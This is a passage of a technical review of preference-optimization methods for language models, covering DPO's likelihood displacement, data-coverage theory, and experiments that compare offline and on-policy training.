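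Adding an SFT term on the preferred answer to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. In the variant of the test prompt, C rises at the first step if the SFT term's weight is above about β/2, or 0.05 at β = 0.1. The term directly opposes displacement, but it also teaches the model to imitate a preferred answer that may be only slightly better than the rejected one.

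*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues that difficult pairs need not be discarded. Its method, MixDPO, uses them for SFT and the rest for DPO. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, it consistently outperformed both Cal-DPO, which modifies the loss, and DPO with an added SFT term. That comparison measured general alignment performance, so it doesn't show whether MixDPO would prevent the loss of refusals.

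### Changing the loss

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* suggests multiplying s₊ by ‖s₋‖/‖s₊‖. To first order, the log-probability of the preferred answer then rises and that of the rejected one falls, unless their scores point in exactly the same direction. In the variant of the test prompt, the factor is 2.8 and the log-probability of C rises, but that of B still rises about four times as fast. The preferred answer can therefore rise without receiving most of the probability taken from the rejected one.

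*ACPO* (2026) applies an asymmetric constraint in vision-language models so that most of the change falls on the rejected answer. Under DPO, the preferred answer's implicit reward rose at first but fell markedly after step 1,000. Under ACPO, it rose by about 8.5 and stayed there. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty from which DPO is derived and looks for alternatives that keep the loss tractable without driving the probabilities of both answers towards zero.

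No single fix has solved displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still treats it as an open problem related to pairs of similar answers, and proposes training from function values instead of gradients.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO's failure to account for answers outside the pair, and adds a term that conserves the pair's total probability. If the term conserved that total exactly in the variant, B could not gain probability, so C would rise from 0.10 to 0.27 per cent after one unit of margin instead of falling to 0.03. But the term would be harmful when both answers in the pair are wrong. If the model were trained on "B over A", the term would keep 99.9 per cent of the probability on A and B, and C could never rise above 0.1 per cent.

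## What a fixed dataset must contain

A model cannot learn that C is the right answer to the test prompt from comparisons between A and B, however many there are. How much it can learn from a dataset depends on how the dataset's answers relate to those of a good policy. Theorists measure this as the ratio of an answer's probability under the good policy to its probability under the distribution that produced the data.

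### Coverage as a ratio

Let μ(y) be the probability that the source of the dataset produces answer y. The source may be the model itself, another model or a human author. The dataset covers a policy π with coefficient M if

π(y)/μ(y) ≤ M for every answer y.

A small M means good coverage. The lowest possible value is 1, when the policy and the source give the same answers equally often. If the policy gives an answer that the source never produces, M is infinite.

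The coefficient limits how much an error can grow when the policy moves away from the data. Suppose a learned reward is wrong by e(y) on answer y. Then

E_π[e²] = E_μ[(π/μ) e²] ≤ M E_μ[e²].

On the test prompt, a reward model that assigns C a reward of 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.001 on the starting model's answers, but 0.957 on the answers of the optimal policy for β = 0.1, which produces C with probability 0.957.

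| Source of the data | A, B and C in the source | M for the optimal policy | M for the worst policy | Chance that 100 stored answers lack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 60%, 39.9%, 0.1% | 957 | 1,000 | 90% |
| A source that knows C | 30%, 20%, 50% | 1.9 | 5 | practically zero |
| A source that never gives C | 60%, 40%, 0% | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The coefficient describes the source, but a small sample can be worse than its source. A hundred stored answers from the starting model usually don't include C, and without C they are no more useful for learning it than answers from a source that never gives C.

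### Why DPO needs broader coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with the usual online pipeline, which first fits a reward model. Both methods use the same stored preference pairs. The reward model scores the policy's new answers, but no annotator labels them, so neither method gains new information about human preferences.

DPO has a proven guarantee when the dataset covers every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. If the reward implied by the trained policy has a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's answers, the objective J falls short of its optimum by at most a constant times M√ε, where M is the coefficient for the worst-covered policy. The online method has the same bound, except that M only has to cover policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. This bound is never worse than DPO's and can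 be much better.

The difference comes from the KL penalty. The online method computes it on answers sampled from the policy, so any move towards answers that the reference rarely gives increases the penalty. If the reward model's output stays between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. DPO applies its penalty only through the answers in the dataset.

Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail without global coverage, using an example with three answers and a reference policy that gives only the first two. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the trained policy's probabilities for those two answers, so lowering both by the same factor and giving the difference to the third answer leaves the loss unchanged. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the implied reward of each of the first two answers allows the policy to give the third answer a probability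 of 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent. The reference policy never gives that answer, so the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity. IPO can fail in the same way.

The loss is infinite only if a probability is exactly zero, and a softmax never assigns zero. If the two stored answers both earned 0 and the reference gave the third answer one time in a million, the divergence would be about 1 and the penalty about 0.1. The proof also shows only that such a policy fits the data, not that gradient descent would reach it.

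Still, DPO can shift probability to answers missing from the dataset. When DPO trained on "C over A" alone, most of the probability first went to B, which no pair contained. DPO pairs should therefore include both the right answer and the wrong answers likely to gain probability during training. SFT on C doesn't need examples of B, because raising C's logit lowers the probability of every other answer.

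Literal global coverage is unattainable for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token answers, so at least one has a probability of 10^(−47) or less, and M for the worst policy is at least 10^47.

The theorem gives the online method no advantage on the test prompt either. With β = 0.1 and rewards of at most 1, the limit on the divergence is 20. Even a policy that always answers C has a divergence of only 6.9, so the limit excludes no policy and M is 1,000 for both methods. The limit would exclude some policies if β were above 0.29, but then the optimal policy would give C a probability of at most 3 per cent. Song and colleagues prove an advantage in avoiding bad answers outside the data, which doesn't help the online method find a good one there.

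Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) is a compromise that adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled answers from the model. In a summarization test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a lower KL divergence than DPO (49 against 69) and a higher win rate (50.5 against 44 per cent), but it still did worse than PPO.

### What similar answers can add

A language model uses the same parameters for different answers, so comparing some answers can provide information about others. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers described by the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward is linear in the features, the reference policy gives each answer one third of the time, and the dataset compares only the first two answers.

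The second answer lies halfway between the others, so the reward must change as much from the second to the third as from the first to the second. If the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, the stored pairs determine both gaps. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the third answer 99 per cent of the time although it never appeared in training. The second answer, which won nearly all its comparisons, falls from 33 to 1 per cent. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the first answer the best. The example works only with the weights swapped.)

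Likelihood displacement can be desirable when every answer in the dataset is mediocre, because a good policy should make all of them less likely. One simulation used 100 answers, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 answers. Both DPO and the online method lowered the probability of preferred answers and raised the probability of the best answer, which was not in the data.

In a second simulation, the 500 answers had no shared features and the dataset compared only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though it had no information about their rewards. This cannot happen if each answer has its own logit, all answers start out equally likely and the trainer uses plain gradient steps, because every step then raises one compared answer's logit by as much as it lowers another's. The starting policy or the optimizer must therefore have contributed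 to the rise.

Generalization helps only if the features the model uses are related to reward. In the shared-vector variant of the test prompt, training on "C over A" moved nearly all the probability to B. If B had been the best answer, the same update on the same stored pair would have been a successful generalization.

### Fresh answers with fresh labels

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, the online learner uses DPO at each round to train on newly labelled pairs from the current policy, with the original model as the reference.

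The analysis assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy is the starting model reweighted by exp(θ·φ(y)), where φ(y) is a known feature vector and θ holds the trainable parameters. It also assumes that some θ within a distance R of the start represents the optimal policy exactly, that answers under the optimal policy vary in every feature direction, and that coverage worsens with distance in a fairly regular way.

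Coverage here is measured over features rather than single answers. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, across all feature directions, of the variance under the optimal policy to the variance under the policy that writes the answers. M(r) is the largest value this coefficient can take when the policy that writes the answers is within distance r of the optimal policy. M(0) is 1, and M(r) can grow as fast as e^(2r).

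For offline learning, the paper proves a lower bound. If the starting model writes n pairs, no method can guarantee a KL error below the order of

M(R)/n

in the worst case, once n is large enough. With fewer pairs, the bound is instead a fixed value that shrinks as the number of features grows. The result applies to DPO and equally to a reward model fitted to the same pairs, however many unlabelled answers the policy then samples. If another model writes the pairs, that model's coverage takes the place of the starting model's. The worst case is a starting model that nearly always gives one answer while the optimal policy spreads its probability almost evenly over many. This differs from the test prompt, where the optimum concentrates on a single rare answer.

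On-policy updates can do better because each round improves the data for the next. If the policy is within r_k of the optimum before a round, its distance afterwards satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

r_(k+1)² ≈ M(r_k)/n.

A large enough first batch brings the policy closer to the optimum, which makes M smaller. The next batch of the same size is then more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a minimum that depends on n. On the test prompt, if the first update raised the probability of C from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the probability ratio for the optimal policy would fall from 957 to 96, and the next batch would contain ten times as many Cs.

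To get within a distance ε of the optimum, offline DPO needs on the order of M(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and M(R) ln(R/ε). With M(R) = 1,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the offline bound comes to 100,000 and the on-policy bound to 10,000. These figures show only how the requirements scale, because the on-policy bound also has a constant of about 2,800 and factors for the number and variance of the features.

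Both methods need a first batch of about M(R) comparisons before they learn anything useful. The paper shows that learning from differences in numerical rewards avoids the noise of preference labels and makes the error fall faster with n, but the first batch still has to grow with the coverage coefficient.

The requirement disappears if the trainer draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to cover every feature direction. Two rounds are then enough, with a batch size that depends on the number of features and not on the starting model's coverage. On the test prompt, such a distribution would include C often from the beginning. For a language model, though, the trainer would have to know the relevant features and find answers that cover them for every prompt.

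### When the policy almost never gives the right answer

Fresh sampling has its own limit, which *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) derives for a simplified language model with frozen features and a trainable last layer. Each prompt has one correct answer of N tokens, each token has k possible values, and a fixed direction in the feature space separates the correct next token from the others by a margin γ.

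If the policy that writes the answers gives the correct one with probability at least α, a version of policy gradient reaches a success rate of 1 − ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

reward checks, leaving out logarithms. No algorithm can do much better under these assumptions. If the correct answer is ten times rarer, the first term is ten times larger. When the starting model does no better on a prompt than guessing each token, α is k^(−N) and the number of checks grows exponentially with the answer's length.

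They prove a similar barrier for the average error over all prompts. In the worst case, improving substantially on a model pretrained by ordinary gradient descent takes exponentially many checks of the final answer, whatever finetuning algorithm the developer uses. In their simulation, success rates that started near zero stayed near zero when the reward checked only the final answer.

Checking each token as the model writes it replaces exponential growth with a number of checks that grows as N times a quantity at most proportional to k. For an answer of 20 tokens with ten choices each, blind guessing succeeds once in 10^20 attempts, while finding the tokens one after another takes on the order of 200 checks. Someone has to build a checker that recognizes a correct beginning, because the training signal comes from it.

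In the first result, α is the probability that the policy writing the answers gives C, and that policy need not be the one being trained. Because the update multiplies reward by score and omits the importance ratio, the same formula covers demonstrations. If a teacher gives C half the time, α is 0.5, even though the student's probability of giving C is 0.001.

Whether fixed data or fresh sampling is the tighter limit thus depends on how often each source produces the right answer.

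| Situation on the test prompt | C in the fixed data's source | C under the current policy | Rarer in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model wrote the data, and training has just begun | 0.1% | 0.1% | Equal |
| The starting model wrote the data, and the policy has since learned C | 0.1% | 50% | The fixed data |
| A teacher wrote the data, and training has just begun | 50% | 0.1% | The policy |
| A model that always gets the prompt wrong wrote the data | 0% | 0.1% | The fixed data |

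If the starting model writes the dataset, sampling again during training can only help, because the policy can become more likely to produce C while the frequency of C in the dataset stays fixed. If a good teacher writes the dataset, the fixed data is better early on, until the policy produces C more often than the teacher does. This favours training on outside data first and on-policy afterwards.

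### Reshaping or extending what a model can do

Many researchers draw the broader conclusion that on-policy training reshapes what a model can already do, while outside data extends it. Zhao and colleagues organize their survey partly around this distinction but allow for exceptions. In their view, SFT can do either, offline preference training usually reshapes existing abilities, and on-policy training with strong guidance can bring previously hard-to-reach solutions within reach. They propose these classifications without testing them.

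Experimenters usually test the claim with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the model has probably become more reliable on problems it could already solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study, Limit-of-RLVR, that often found this pattern and sometimes found that pass@k fell at large k. It also cites researchers who reached more optimistic conclusions by judging the reasoning as well as the final answer, or by training for longer under careful control. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite work supporting the sceptical view, in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, without any reinforcement learning, matched or beat reinforcement learning.

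Cai and colleagues ran their own comparison on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled 256 answers to every training problem with three random seeds, and grouped the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had not solved within 256. They trained the model with SFT on a teacher's structured solutions to these 20 problems, then with GRPO on a wider set of problems. They repeated the whole cycle three times.

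On three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. The version with teacher solutions raised it by 9.8 points over the base models and also raised pass@1 for every model. The few dozen teacher solutions seem to have made a large difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because this version also chose its training problems by difficulty and adjusted the choice each round.

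Pass@256 is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A gain can come from reshaping, which makes answers the model could already produce more likely. For example, raising the success rate on a problem from 0.1 to 2 per cent raises the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 23 to 99 per cent. Lucky guesses also count as successes. Two of the three benchmarks come from the AIME competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time.

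Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding experiment also provides direct evidence that on-policy training can take a model beyond what it could sample. At first, the model never sampled a solution to the hard graphs, but it learned to solve them without a teacher's solutions after the trainer added graphs of medium difficulty. Success on the medium graphs made solutions to the hard ones likely enough to sample, an effect that a calculation for a single prompt leaves out.

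So the claim holds for a single prompt if "can already do" means "can do in as many answers as the trainer can practically sample". Across prompts, it is at best a tendency. Outside data also doesn't always extend a model's abilities. If the stored pairs contain answers that the model already gives often, training on them can only change the relative probabilities of those answers.

### Offline data as preparation for reinforcement learning

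When supervised finetuning (SFT) on outside data precedes reinforcement learning, it matters how well the resulting model learns afterwards. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on logic puzzles with a range of supervised losses and then applied identical reinforcement learning to each. The ranking of the losses often changed after reinforcement learning. For one 1.7-billion-parameter model, the loss that trained only on tokens to which the model already gave high probability ranked best after SFT but worst after reinforcement learning. Neither pass@k with a large k nor majority-vote accuracy, both measured after SFT, reliably predicted the final ranking.

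They attribute this to the difference between the answers in the data and those that the model writes for itself later. Suppose the stored solutions usually continue a step A with B and then C, while the model would almost never do so. SFT then prepares it for a path that it will rarely follow during reinforcement learning. Their remedy, PEAR, reduces the weight of such steps. In its token-level form, the loss on token t has the weight

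Π_(j>t) π(y_j | earlier tokens) / μ(y_j | earlier tokens),

which compares how likely the rest of the stored answer is under the model and under the data's source. The trainer clips extreme values and can discount long products. Another form gives every token the ratio for the whole answer.

After the same reinforcement learning, a 1.7-billion-parameter model first trained with PEAR reached 38.3 per cent pass@1 on the puzzles, compared with 13.1 per cent for one first trained with ordinary SFT. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@8 on AIME 2025 was 35 per cent with PEAR and 5 per cent with SFT. These are the largest gains that Zhang and colleagues report, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The PEAR models' parameters also changed less during reinforcement learning than those of the SFT models.

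PEAR appears to conflict with the case for outside data, because it discounts answers the model is unlikely to give. On the test prompt, if a teacher answers C half the time, the whole-answer ratio is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 before clipping, which removes almost all of the demonstration's weight. The token-level form avoids this for a one-token answer, because a token's weight doesn't include its own probability. But in a longer solution, a single step with very low probability under the model reduces the weight of every token before it.

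Although the two studies used different methods, the outside answers that worked in both may have supplied steps the model lacked while staying similar enough to its own answers that it could continue from them. Cai and colleagues chose problems close to the limit of what the model could solve, not the hardest ones available. For the puzzles, Zhang and colleagues used about 100,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-8B, a model of the same family as most of those they trained. Neither study varied this similarity independently, so it is unknown how far outside data can depart from the model's own answers before it stops helping.

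## Experiments that compare fixed data with on-policy sampling

When the stored answers come from the starting model, the proportion of good answers in the data can rise only if the trainer samples new ones. Several of the best-controlled comparisons create this situation by storing answers from the starting model or by first training the model to imitate the stored answers. They then measure how much sampling new answers helps.

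The experiments below report averages over whole benchmarks. None of them measured the gradient for individual prompts or sorted prompts by initial reward variance, as Razin and colleagues did in 2023. Benchmark averages can show that newly sampled answers help, but a method can raise an average without learning anything on prompts that the model almost always fails.

### The same loss on stored and fresh pairs

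Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained 770-million-parameter T5 models with the IPO loss, either offline on a fixed preference dataset or online on pairs of responses sampled from the current policy. They relabelled the dataset with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgement. The offline runs trained directly on these labels. The online runs used a smaller preference model, trained on the same labels, to label the newly sampled pairs, so both kinds of run had the same information about preferences.

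Since a policy can score higher by moving further from its starting point, the experiments compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. On all four tasks (summarization, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations), the online runs generally had a higher win rate at the same divergence and reached a higher peak. The gap was largest for summarization and helpful dialogue. The offline runs had the advantage of a search over learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting.

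They then tested five explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers are more varied | Save all pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Stored answers are too poor | Store answers from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Offline policies are worse at judging pairs | Compare each policy's accuracy with its win rate | Preference models judged better, but a policy's accuracy didn't predict its win rate |
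| The contrastive loss is at fault | Use SFT on the better answer of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank, but slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. If the saved pairs stay in their original order, offline training repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Shuffling changes only the order, yet it removes most of the online run's advantage. During an online run, each pair contains answers that the policy is likely to give at that moment. After shuffling, a pair may contain two answers that the model would write only much later in training. A little shuffling did no harm, so the pairs don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

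Tang and colleagues conclude that data coverage alone cannot explain the gap, but their other results limit this conclusion. With SFT on the better answers, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the shuffled data also came closer to matching online training on two of three tasks. The order of the data may therefore matter mainly for contrastive losses and small models. In any case, a developer can't collect the shuffled data without first running the online training.

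A further experiment helps explain why excellent stored answers were so little use. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. Pairs from two later stages of online training worked poorly, even when the stages differed greatly in quality. This may be because, as in the test prompt, the pair "C over A" lowers the probability of an answer the model often gives, while a pair of C and another rare answer changes only the logits of those two. A and B then stay as likely relative to each other as before, and the model keeps giving mostly those answers for a long time.

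The offline policies learned to classify 60 to 70 per cent of the stored pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed at or slightly below 50 per cent but generated better answers. The likelihood of the dataset's preferred answers fell in every run, and fell most in the offline runs. This effect, called likelihood displacement, did not stop offline training from improving the policy.

Tang and colleagues list their use of open datasets and of models well below the state of the art as limitations. The preference model that simulated human judgement also determined the win rates, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges with different tastes.

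### DPO against PPO

Other early comparisons changed both the loss and the source of the answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods using the same base models and preference data, reducing larger datasets to 60,908 examples. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO scored 3.4 points higher. With StackExchange data, only PPO improved on the SFT model.

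PPO in this comparison used a different loss, answers sampled from the current policy during training, and a separate reward model. Any of these could have caused its lead, and the averages don't show which one did.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme example of the failure that Song and colleagues describe. In it, a policy minimizes the DPO loss, but 90 per cent of the time it gives an answer that the reference policy never gives. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out.

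In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) classified methods by whether they sample from the current policy, train on a sample more than once, and lower the probability of bad answers, which they call a negative gradient. PPO does all three, DPO on stored pairs has only the negative gradient, and SFT on preferred answers does none. The experiments ranged from small bandit problems to language models trained on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

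Sampling from the policy generally helped, as did using a negative gradient, which lowers the probability of bad answers. Combining them helped more. When the best answers were already likely under the reference policy, offline supervised methods could work well without either. When the best answers were unlikely, sampling from the policy generally helped, and a negative gradient also helped if the preference data lay far from the reference policy.

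This is compatible with the theorem on vanishing gradients if the reward rises gradually toward the best answers, even though policy gradient stalls when good answers are rare. Suppose that a policy's answers are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that training can shift the mean, and that good answers lie above 5. If the reward is one fifth of the number, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the mean is 0.2. If the reward is 1 above 5 and 0 below, the gradient is about 0.0000015. Good answers are equally rare in both cases, but the gradual reward gives a gradient more than 100,000 times larger.

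Tajwar and colleagues illustrate on-policy training as a policy shifting step by step towards a peak in the reward. A learned reward model for summaries or conversations may provide a gradually rising reward, but a program that only marks a final answer as right or wrong usually doesn't, and neither does the test prompt.

They explain the advantage over supervised methods by the direction of the KL divergence. Weighted likelihood pushes up the probability of all the good answers at once, whereas policy gradient can concentrate on a few and so move probability faster. But their supervised baselines learn from the preferred answers in ordinary comparison data, so the slow movement they observed need not occur when SFT applies the same loss to supplied solutions to problems the model cannot solve.

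### How often the answers need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers written by a copy of the model. The copy received the trained weights every s updates, and they varied s. For mathematics, they used problems from NuminaMath and a program that compared the model's result with a reference answer. DPO trained on one right and one wrong answer per problem, both chosen at random. For instruction following, they used 1,000 user requests from WildChat, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B selected the best and worst answers as a pair.

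The table shows accuracy in per cent on three mathematics test sets. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores come from a GPT-4 judge, and AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for answer length.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
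| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of on-policy DPO's improvement on the mathematics tests and AlpacaEval 2, and about a quarter on Arena-Hard. In mathematics, sampling new answers every 100 updates was enough to recover the rest. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling is harmless, and with Ritter and colleagues' coding runs, in which the model that wrote the answers was up to 400 updates behind the model being trained.

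For instruction following, intervals of 5 and 10 came close to on-policy DPO with this judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, however, the Arena-Hard score was 43.0 at s = 10 and 50.4 at s = 1. GRPO scored highest on that benchmark with GPT-4o as judge, at 54.3, so the ranking of DPO and GRPO depends partly on the judge.

Neither DPO nor GRPO got a training signal from mathematics problems whose sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect. In runs combining both tasks, Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch. That fraction is the closest their experiment comes to measuring reward variance, but it doesn't separate problems the model always solves from those it never solves, or show whether the unsolved ones became solvable later.

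The similar scores are consistent with the calculations for self-written pairs, where DPO and policy gradient take closely related steps. The methods weight prompts differently, but this seems to have mattered little on these benchmarks. This version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a group with one right answer in eight gets less than half the weight of an evenly split group. DPO initially gives pairs from either group the same weight.

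The stored answers in the offline runs came from the starting model, so the experiment compares a model's older answers with its newer ones, not on-policy training with a dataset from a better source. Some DPO runs also kept the reference policy fixed while others updated it along with the generating copy, so the interval wasn't always the only change. The standard errors (about 1 to 2 points on Math500 and 4 to 7 on AMC23) come from sampling the trained models 50 times, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

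### Offline training that kept up

*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a research agent without on-policy reinforcement learning. The agent answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and combining what it finds, often over more than ten steps. The researchers first finetuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful search sessions from stronger models. The finetuned model then made several attempts at each task, and another model scored them. Finally, they trained the finetuned model with DPO on about 21,000 pairs that matched the two best attempts with the two worst.

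The table gives the percentage of questions solved on the first attempt. It includes two other agents, which their developers trained with reinforcement learning.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B after SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| OffSeeker-8B after DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| WebExplorer-8B after reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
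| WebSailor-v2-30B after SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B after reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 |

OffSeeker beat WebExplorer on three of six benchmarks (GAIA, HLE and WebWalkerQA) and lost on the other three. On BrowseComp-ZH, it also slightly outscored the older WebSailor-32B, which has four times as many parameters. Zhou and colleagues credit the quality and quantity of their data, and the agent did have most of its ability after SFT. Of the experiments here, this one best supports using a fixed dataset from stronger models, because they could demonstrate complete searches that an untrained 8-billion-parameter model might rarely finish.

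The comparison does not rule out a benefit from reinforcement learning, because the agents differ in their training data, and some also differ in size and base model. In the one large before-and-after comparison, reinforcement learning raised WebSailor-v2 by 15.8 points on BrowseComp-ZH, while DPO raised OffSeeker by 2.4. But DeepDive-9B's score on the same benchmark fell from 15.7 to 15.1 with reinforcement learning. A direct test would train OffSeeker's supervised model to completion with DPO and, separately, with reinforcement learning, then compare the results.

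In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report a case in which offline DPO did better than online DPO. They wanted to improve models in several European languages without collecting preferences in each. EuroLLM-9B or the smaller aya-3B generated 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's mean became the rejected one. They used each prompt's reward spread only to select these pairs and did not relate it to what the model learned.

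Zhang, Basirat and Elliott compared offline and online DPO directly by training EuroLLM-9B on Danish tasks. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and held that gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and fluctuated more. They suggest that online training creates a feedback loop in which the policy keeps adapting to the reward model's biases. A fixed dataset limits this because the reward model labels the answers only once.

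That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it because it covered one language, found a difference of less than one point, and sampled only 16 answers per prompt in the online version. The paper calls the result suggestive.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also trained EuroLLM-9B on answers from aya-3B to test whether the answers had to be the model's own. In the multilingual setting, the average improvement over the seven languages was about 0.4 points with its own answers and 0.2 with aya-3B's. They conclude that the origin of the answers matters more than their quality. But the difference is small, and aya-3B is also a smaller and generally weaker model, so its answers differed in quality as well as origin.

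In the same experiments, DPO worked better than running SFT on the highest-scoring answers. SFT often lowered scores, by as much as 10.6 points for aya-3B in Italian. However, SFT's learning rate was 40 times DPO's, which could explain much of the decline.

### Fresh answers or a better judge

As in Song and colleagues' analysis, a reward model trained on the same comparisons as offline DPO adds no information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* formalizes this by proving that offline DPO and reinforcement learning with that reward model produce the same policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. Its experiments investigate why the two methods differ in practice.

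The experiments used the DPO loss throughout to train Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same comparisons. For what the paper calls online DPO, a model generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model chose the best and worst as a pair. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

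| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| "Online" DPO on summaries from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| "Online" DPO on summaries from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The gain of about 6 points must come from the use of the SFT model's own summaries, the choice of the best and worst of 25, or the reward model's labels. Extra gradient steps don't explain it, since offline DPO and DPO on the SFT model's summaries took the same number. Resampling doesn't either, since the SFT model wrote its summaries before DPO training began. Because that set was fixed, the method is offline in the sense used here. CROCO's "offline" method and Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO for instruction following work in much the same way.

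*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favours the explanation that, for many tasks, a rule that recognizes a good answer is simpler than a policy that produces one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. The on-policy pipeline first learns a simple reward model, then searches only among policies that are optimal for such a model. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but correspond to needlessly complicated rewards.

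Several observations support this. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively easy. The paper also predicts that the gap should close when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9 per cent, and a further round on new summaries raised it only to 23.2 per cent. When the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a hidden reference summary, offline DPO scored 0.354, and 0.352 after the further round.

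These tests changed other things besides how hard the summaries were to judge. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so a stored dataset covers a larger share of them. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model can't see the reference summary and so gives poor labels, and new summaries with poor labels would be of little use under almost any explanation of why online methods do better. The stored pairs in that test also came from the policy itself, which removes another possible advantage of the online method.

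The paper rules out explanations based on reward variance because DPO uses only which answer won, not the size of the reward gap. This reasoning is correct for the scale of the rewards, but the rarity of good answers would still matter. On the test prompt, a set of 25 answers includes C only 2.5 per cent of the time, so the judge usually has no chance to prefer it.

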